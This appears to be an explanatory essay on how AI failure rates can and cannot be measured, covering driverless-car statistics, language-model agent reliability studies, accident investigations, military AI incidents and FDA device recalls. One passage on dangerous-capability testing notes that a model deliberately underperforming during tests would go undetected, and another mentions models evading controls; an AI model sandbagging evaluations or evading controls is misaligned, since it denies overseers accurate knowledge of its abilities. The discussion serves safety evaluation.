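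Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, so researchers can use them as a stand-in for deaths. This assumes that driverless cars have about as many deaths per injury as human drivers do. They might not, since they avoid some human mistakes and make others. The human figures are also uncertain. By one estimate, about a quarter of injuries go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The human benchmark also changes over time. The death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

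### When the software changes

Strictly speaking, a carmaker that updates its driving software has to measure the new version's safety separately. The 100-car fleet covers about 22 million miles a year, so with a new version every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. If nobody died that month, the company could conclude only that the new version's death rate was below about 165 per 100 million miles, some 150 times the human rate. It would, however, have just enough miles to draw a useful conclusion about crashes.

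Throwing away the old miles after every small change seems too strict, since most updates leave most of the software alone and engineers usually have reasons to expect an improvement. One of the researchers who reworked the RAND problem at City University in London discussed this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He and his colleagues studied how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers had before the car went on the road, and later extended the method to cars that change. He wrote that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that engineers' final confidence depends heavily on what they could justify at the start.

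Some of the old version's record can therefore count as evidence about an updated version, but only as much as someone can justify by explaining what changed. In a conventional program, an engineer can often point to the altered lines. Retraining a neural network may shift its behaviour in situations nobody meant to change, so the old record is a weaker guide to how the new version will behave.

### A billion hours

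The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a much harder target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this target. Even with 10,000 copies running around the clock, that would take 34 years.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of a life-critical system to be tested at once. They also examined whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that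 trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style target after 23 repairs, but the twenty-third bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Redundancy looked more promising. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, the aircraft follows the majority, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Redundancy works well for hardware, because engineers can give each computer its own box and power supply. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers would need the same impossible amount of testing as before to show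 that joint failures are rare enough for an aircraft.

Aircraft fly anyway because engineers do more than test them. They list the ways each part could fail and work out what would happen next. For some programs, they can prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. They also add backups, restrict the conditions in which a system may operate, and monitor it in service to correct problems early. A driverless car that runs only on mapped streets in dry weather, for example, has fewer situations to handle, so a trial there gives better evidence of how it will behave. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of difficult scenarios and pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as results come in.

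Some of these measures are easy to apply to AI. A hospital can have a doctor check the program's reading, and a carmaker can fit a separate emergency brake. Design analysis is harder to apply. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, points out that no established theory explains how deep neural networks will behave on cases unlike their training data. He wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on hybrids of neural networks and older, rule-based AI, which he considers the best candidates for systems with guaranteed performance. It is not yet known whether such hybrids would be as capable as neural networks alone.

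The aviation case supports both sides of the dispute over priorities. It supports critics who say that a good demonstration proves little about safety, but it also shows that engineers have long made life-or-death decisions without a measured failure rate. Butler and Finelli concluded that the choice between redundancy and mathematical proof for flight-control software must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can settle. A person who refuses to consider extinction risk without a measured rate is asking for more than the designers of that software could provide.

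### How reliable language models are

Language models fail often enough that researchers can study them with far fewer trials. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote about the capability-reliability gap, have since helped to measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. It compares 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 general research questions and 26 airline customer-service requests.

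Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. They used the results to calculate 12 measures of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of mistakes.

The main measure of consistency gives an agent a score of (2*q* − 1)² on each task, where *q* is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. An airline agent that approves the same valid refund request three times out of five scores 0.04. Consistency differs from average accuracy because two agents can both succeed 60 per cent of the time overall, but if one always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn not to give it those tasks.

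Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research questions. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence better matched their average success rate. But on the research questions, they had become no better at telling which answers were wrong. A doctor using such a system needs to know which patient's result to check, and confidence that is accurate only on average doesn't help with that. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded.

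These results are compatible with agents failing less often than they did in 2024, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. An agent that went from always failing the same 40 per cent of its tasks to always failing the same 10 per cent would keep a perfect consistency score, though its users would suffer far fewer failures. Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model will automatically be reliable, noting that this is true only of a model that is nearly always right. Present models are not close to that on realistic tasks, though the newest models in the study date from May 2026 and stronger ones have come out since.

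The study is also far too small to find rare failures. An agent that succeeds five times out of five on a task could still have a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Even if an agent succeeded on all 825 attempts at the research questions, that would show only that its failure rate was no more than about one in 275. Counting failures also requires a correct answer key. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original test, 24 contained errors, and nearly all the agents looked more predictable once the researchers removed those tasks.

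A later study, *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), gave two small models 50 tasks involving patient records, such as ordering a test or a drug, and ran each task five times with nothing changed. It used two settings for how much randomness the models add to their answers. At the higher setting, one model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed from run to run. In 28 of them they differed in a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested, and in 26 the model placed an order on some runs and none on others. At the lower setting, neither model varied in that clinical content.

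Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that none of their rates generalise. The models were weak, passing fewer than a third of their attempts, and a hospital would be unlikely to let them order drugs. The more lasting finding is that the benchmark, which normally scores one attempt per task, gave every attempt at 22 of the 43 tasks the same failing mark even though the model had done materially different things. A hospital that looked only at the marks would not learn that one run had ordered the wrong dose and another had ordered nothing.

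Repeating a task can also reveal where failures cluster. *GardenBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts the same questions to models on different days, cites a finding that an agent's success rate can fall from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent when it has to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had an independent 60 per cent chance on every attempt at every task, it would pass all eight less than 2 per cent of the time. The 25 per cent figure suggests that the agent is dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which is useful to know when deciding what to let it do.

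### Looking for failures nobody has seen

Even an unlikely failure happens regularly when a model is used heavily. A model that gives dangerous advice once in a million answers would do so about 100 times a day if it gave 100 million answers a day. Finding that failure by sampling answers at random would take a million attempts on average, and estimating its rate would take many more. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves effort by starting many answers, checking partway through which ones seem to be heading for the failure, and focusing more on those. The method needs a definition of the failure in advance, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of.

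*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from the study of wildlife to failures that nobody has thought of. A naturalist who keeps finding new species should expect to find more, while one who has seen nothing new for months has probably seen most of the common species. Similarly, a developer can record each new kind of failure during testing and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will produce another. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so stopping at a lucky moment can't produce a misleading pass.

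The basic guarantee holds only if the test tasks come from the same mix that users will bring, and a developer can't be sure of that before release. Li and colleagues extend the guarantee to cases where the mix differs in a known way. The limit covers how often new kinds of failure will appear, not how much harm they will do.

Developers run similar tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent could set up its own infrastructure without permission. Because agents rarely complete such a task, testers divide it into steps and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time. With four steps and ten failed attempts at each, they can be 97.5 per cent confident that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, if every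 failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results cover only ten attempts.

Both figures rely on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, but the test does not check this. A model that deliberately underperformed during the test would succeed more often in real use, and repeating the test would not reveal this.

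### Failures without a rate

The rates of many AI failures in hospitals and cars could in principle be measured, but nobody has measured them yet. If a hospital group ran 10,000 scans a week through an AI program and the program made no mistakes, three weeks of scans would be enough to show that it misreads fewer than one in 10,000. But doctors would have to establish the right answer for all 30,000 scans, which would account for most of the expense, and any mistake they shared with the program would go uncounted. The 25 deaths that Cummings counted can't be turned into a rate because the number of miles driven is unknown. Supporters of putting documented failures first can therefore say that people could measure these rates, but not that they already have.

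More testing, however, would not supply a rate for extinction. If each of the past ten years counts as a trial in which AI could have wiped out humanity, the absence of an extinction rules out only annual risks above about 26 per cent. The evidence is weaker still because AI changed between 2016 and 2026, so the years are not repeated trials of one system. Any surviving record would also show no extinction, since nobody would be left to keep a record after one. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a post on an online forum, calls a perfect track record "necessary yet insufficient" as evidence of safety.

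Researchers can measure some of the steps that would lead to extinction, such as how often models break rules, evade controls or complete parts of a dangerous task. Estimating the probability of extinction from these rates requires an argument about how the steps would combine, and no number of trials can replace that argument.

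## Accident investigations

Investigators can explain a failure even when it is too rare for anyone to calculate a rate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates serious transport accidents. It looks for causes without assigning blame, and by law, lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages. There are detailed official records of crashes involving Uber, Cruise and Tesla cars. Marcetic based much of his argument on two military cases from 2026, which are much less well documented.

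### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving software. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's records.

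| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Drove on |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns | Drove on |
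| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Registered an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown |

The sensors tracked the woman from about 350 feet away until the impact, but the software predicted her path incorrectly. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and a typical goal for that type of object, such as following the lane for a car or a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When one classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software used the assumed goal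 and predicted that she would move along the next lane, clear of the car.

Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could have predicted this failure, although Cummings has warned that AI failures are hard to predict. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving.

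The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour, and then, by design, held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause the kind of phantom braking that Tesla owners later reported. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to step in, although no alarm sounded to alert her. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even if hard braking would have softened the impact.

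The faulty prediction mattered more than the delay. Under Uber's own limits on how hard the software could brake, the car needed roughly 140 feet to stop from 45 miles an hour. It was still 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, but the software predicted that the woman would move along the next lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to allow for jaywalking. In a simulation of the crash, the car running the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her. Because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied for months, the result is better evidence of what went wrong than of how safe the new version was.

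The operator looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards where she had put her phone. A police officer who drove the car along the same road four nights later could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for.

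The records also show that about 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm warned the operator that the software was about to switch itself off, and she took control three seconds later. A person who responds well to alarms may still be bad at watching a road for 40 minutes when nothing seems to need attention. The NTSB called this "automation complacency" and described her long distraction as a typical effect of it.

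Uber had removed two safeguards that could have made up for this. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set rules for which system had priority, so the two systems could run together.

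The other safeguard was a second person in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while another made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Its managers rarely checked videos of operators at work, but in less than a year they caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the videos of this operator.

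The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also cited Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The classification errors appear only in the detailed findings, not in the statement of probable cause. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

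### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise ran robotaxis in San Francisco without human drivers. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in another car hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her, then stopped. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

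Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but only if the software has correctly identified what the vehicle hit. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when they began briefing officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had meant to show officials the dragging on video rather than describe it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The case shows how much the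 record of AI failures depends on what companies choose to report, because an outsider who saw only the first part of the video would have blamed the human driver for everything.

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. Joshua Brown was using it near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 when a lorry turned across the road in front of him. His car went under the trailer and he died. According to the NTSB's 2017 report, Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a vehicle crossing the car's path, and neither Brown nor the car braked. During the 37 minutes of the trip that Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

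The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way combined with Brown's inattention. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown stop paying attention for so long. Tesla had sold the system without an effective way to keep drivers watching the road, whereas Uber had removed an existing safeguard.

NHTSA, the road safety regulator, closed its own inquiry into Brown's crash in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It later became more demanding. In December 2023, after a longer NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers. The following April, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the change was enough. In October 2025 it began another, into reports that Tesla's more advanced software, called Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

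### The invented nuclear cargo

No official body has published an account of the false report about a Chinese ship. The story comes from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described how the report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

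Some of the detail is available only second-hand, from *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article that opposes AI targeting and summarises CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reached its false conclusion by combining public shipping data with secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. That second step may have done as much damage as the first, because officers assume that somebody has already checked a document in that format.

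Even if CNN's sources are right about the error, nobody has published what the analyst asked or the chatbot answered. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, or it may have drawn a bad inference from goods that also have civilian uses. These errors would need different remedies. The Pentagon did not comment, and neither the ship nor the chatbot has been publicly identified.

According to Jacobin, CNN traced the incident partly to younger analysts who trust AI too readily and partly to the Pentagon's push to adopt it quickly under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Clark (2025), who had served as an intelligence officer in special operations units, had warned of this danger the year before in *The Dangers of Overreliance*. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*. Defense One (2026) reports that a study from the Wharton business school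 found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the death toll at 175 or more; in later reports it is above 150, including at least 123 children. Turse reported in March that the Pentagon had attributed the strike to an American "targeting error", but President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American.

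Bloomberg reported part of the explanation that month, citing people familiar with an unpublished military investigation. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum post, reproduces a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT. According to the summary, the official target database listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that it was a school, but recorded this in a separate tool that was not connected to the database, and the correction never reached the commanders. RT is a poor source on an American atrocity, but *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026), posted on a news site, quotes a sentence from the original story that also mentions the missed remark and the unconnected systems.

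In September Bloomberg reported more of the findings. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), lists outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and too much trust in AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staff cuts, including at the office responsible for protecting civilians.

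The AI tool was Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies. According to Defense One (2026), Maven searches intelligence databases for possible targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage after a strike. It made a very fast campaign possible. With its help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every minute and a half, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

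Military staff reportedly trusted Maven to catch errors, but a program that compares databases can't find a mistake that all of them share. The 2019 correction was in a tool outside the official system. Recent satellite images might have revealed the school if someone had loaded them. If Palantir didn't design Maven to look for such errors, the staff were relying on a check that didn't exist.

The role of other AI systems is unclear. CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the strike, and a source told CBS that people still ran the targeting process. Anthropic's terms require humans to make any decision about a military target. A person who approves a target after a few minutes meets that requirement, so it is little evidence of how carefully people made this decision.

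Commentators drew lessons about AI long before most of these details came out. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The later reports support the worry about people relying too much on machines, but they do not show that Maven chose the school independently or misread anything.

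### Whether these were AI failures

Different writers have blamed different parties for the same events. Campbell (2026) used the headline *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, while The Straits Times, summarising the same CNN story, wrote that an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Autopilot drove Joshua Brown to his death, but the NTSB named the lorry driver first in its statement of the cause. Marcetic called AI "directly responsible" for civilian deaths in military operations, citing the Minab strike as an example, though he also described trust in Maven as one part of a longer chain of decisions.

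The Tempe crash fits a pattern that many people now see in AI accidents. A model makes an error, the person who should catch it doesn't, and an organisation has already removed something that would have protected against both. The other cases fit it less closely. Cruise had removed the driver from its car, so there was no driver to catch the error. With the Chinese ship, people caught the error, but very late. In Minab, the earliest known error was in a database, and an analyst had spotted it seven years before the strike.

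Crash reports show many failures of human supervision partly because of how cases are selected. If an operator sees a pedestrian in time and brakes, the NTSB has no crash to investigate. The reports therefore include many operators who failed and very few who succeeded, and would do so even if operators nearly always succeeded. Investigators also already know the outcome, which makes it easier to identify the safeguard that would have changed it.

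"AI failure" is arguably the wrong name, because the machines did what people had designed them to do. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems used in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed and that people might be unable to keep up. Uber's car recorded no sensor or software faults on the night of the Tempe crash. It discarded the woman's past positions and held back the brakes because engineers had decided it should. This fits Cummings's point that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer.

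The Tempe software had an identifiable flaw that would have endangered other pedestrians, however attentive the person behind the wheel was. Dismissing the crash as human error would excuse almost any machine. A bridge that collapses because an engineer miscalculated the load has still failed, and calling the collapse human error does not help the next engineer work out what to change.

It seems better to ask which changes would have prevented the death than to divide its cause into shares that add up to 100 per cent, since any one of several changes might have been enough. Better software prevented the collision in Uber's simulation, and Volvo's automatic braking did so in most of Volvo's simulations. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

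Courts have to divide responsibility anyway. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. These percentages divide legal liability and do not measure how much Autopilot contributed to the death.

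The name given to a failure affects which remedy people choose. Uber could have blamed the Tempe crash only on the operator's misconduct, dismissed her and kept the software. It could also have blamed only the software, corrected the predictions and still sent people out alone to watch the road for hours. In Minab, connecting two databases might have saved the school, while a more accurate model might have made no difference.

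People who want documented failures to come first can rely heavily on the three car cases, because each left a record of what the software did. The cargo report is weaker evidence, since it depends on anonymous sources and nobody has published the chatbot's answer. The Minab strike is a documented case of people relying too much on AI, but nobody has yet documented an error by the AI itself, so it fits better in the argument about how institutions use these tools than in a list of model errors.

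### From one case to a rate

A single well-investigated case can establish that something is possible and explain how it happens. The NTSB's investigation of the March 2018 crash showed how a car could track a person for more than five seconds and still drive into her, which a developer might have doubted was possible. Any company can now check whether its own software also discards an object's history. This is a great advantage over the extinction scenarios, which have no completed example to investigate.

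The investigation could not show how often such a failure would happen. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times when the woman died. If each trip counts as a trial, one death is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 trips and one in two million. This range probably overstates the danger, because people examined the route's record only after someone had died there.

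Uber would not have found the problem by studying minor accidents either. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. Kalra and Paddock suggested that researchers could use common crashes as a stand-in for rare deaths. Uber's record shows how that can mislead, since a fleet that mostly gets hit from behind may also have a flaw that kills pedestrians.

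An accident investigation also describes a system at one moment. Uber had already rewritten the relevant parts of its software by the time the NTSB published its findings, so the report describes a version no longer in use. The lesson about watching a machine for long periods is less dated, because people have not changed as fast as the software. But investigators can't tell from crashes alone how often supervisors miss an error. They would also need to know how often supervisors catch one, and Uber's operators recorded that only when they took the wheel and noted why.

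## Recalls, injury reports and incident counts

Registries of AI failures cover medical devices, cars, and incidents of every kind that editors collect from the news. They list hundreds or thousands of failures with a few lines on each, so they should show how common failures are better than an accident investigation, which explains one failure in detail. But each total depends on who has to report failures and whether anyone notices them.

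### Recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. Most of them reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to run a new trial on patients. If a fault appears later, the maker usually recalls the device, which can mean taking it back or only correcting its software or instructions. A recall therefore shows that someone found a fault, but not that the fault hurt anyone.

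*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 per cent, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. A clinical performance study tests how well a device works in medical use. Makers recalled 2.6 per cent of the 505 devices that had such a study, 7.8 per cent of the 218 that had none, and 7.2 per cent of the 180 for which public documents left this unclear.

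The gap in these figures, which suggests that testing prevents recalls, shrinks in a statistical model that Ren and colleagues built to allow for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. For devices with missing study information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, meaning recalls came 1.39 times as fast as for devices with a study. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data fit anything from slightly slower recalls to recalls three and a half times as fast. Ren and colleagues counted this as an increased risk because they required only an 80 per cent probability that the ratio was above 1, a looser test than most medical studies use.

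Hardware made a much clearer difference. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone, and in the model the combined devices had a hazard ratio of 4.45. Some of the reported problems with AI-enabled devices were electrical faults, contamination or overheating. A scanner recalled because of its wiring counts as a recalled AI device even if its AI worked perfectly.

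Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link between recalls and testing. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, and 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7), but Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. Both teams also started from the FDA's list, so they studied largely the same devices, and the second result does little to confirm the first.

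Lee and colleagues also found that 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This is partly because the FDA had cleared many of the AI devices only recently, and a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by November 2024. Many recalls still came early after allowing for the shorter follow-up, with makers recalling an estimated 3.4 per cent of devices in the first year and 8.2 per cent within five years. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that AI devices have twice the usual recall rate. If that claim comes from Lee and colleagues, it is a misreading, because they found that recalls came early, not that they were twice as common.

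Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. Recalls are common for other devices too. Of the high-risk therapeutic devices that US regulators approved over a decade, more than a third later had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Those devices do riskier jobs than most AI software, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is safer. But a recall rate of 5 or 6 per cent is not alarming by itself.

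### Trials behind the devices

Most AI medical devices have never been through a trial that measured whether patients did better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and four of those trials were retrospective. Three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the registered trials.

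Reviews differ on how many devices have clinical studies because they define a study differently. Ren and colleagues found clinical performance studies for more than half of their devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, 305 of which came with a description of how the maker had collected its data. For 252 of those, the maker had used existing records, for example by running the software on stored scans whose diagnoses doctors already knew. Such a test measures accuracy, but not whether patients live longer when a hospital uses the program. Only six of the 691 devices had a randomised trial.

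Three is a minimum, because Abulibdeh and colleagues relied on public registries and links in the FDA's summaries and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of ordinary devices, many of which reach the market by the same route with equally thin evidence. The count supports the complaint that hospitals use AI without knowing its effects, but it can't be added to a tally of failures, because an untested device is not necessarily a bad one.

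### Injuries around a surgical navigation system

Injuries and malfunctions go into a separate FDA database called MAUDE. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning about them, or within five working days for certain high-risk events. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but makers supply more than 95 per cent of the entries, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. The naming system for medical devices has no code for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), so anyone studying AI has to search by product name and read the results.

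The best-known reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm to it in 2021. According to Babel's *Medical device manufacturers are actively integrating AI into their devices*, which summarises a Reuters investigation from February 2026, the system drew seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury in its first three years on the market. After Acclarent added AI, the number of reports rose to about 100.

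Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI had contributed to their injuries. According to Futurism, one suit accuses Acclarent of lowering its safety standards to rush the technology out and of aiming for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of it. Acclarent denied the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury. It said the reports showed only that surgeons had been using TruDi when something went wrong. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* adds that Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims and that the FDA does not intend its device reports to determine causes.

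Integra is right about what a report proves. Sinus surgery takes place close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, and surgeons injured patients there long before they had navigation software. But Acclarent did recall one version of the TruDi software because the screen showed the tip of a particular scraping instrument in the wrong place. The FDA record attributes the problem to software and lists leaking spinal fluid, damaged vision and damage to the base of the skull as possible results. The recall makes it more plausible that the system misled some surgeons. It does not show whether AI was responsible, because an ordinary programming mistake could cause such an error as easily as machine learning could.

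The rise from eight reports to about 100 is also hard to interpret without the number of operations. If many more surgeons bought the system after 2021, reports would have risen even without any increase in danger. Lawyers and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would not have reported before. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2026), a study of a different treatment, lists both this "stimulated reporting" and under-reporting among the weaknesses of MAUDE.

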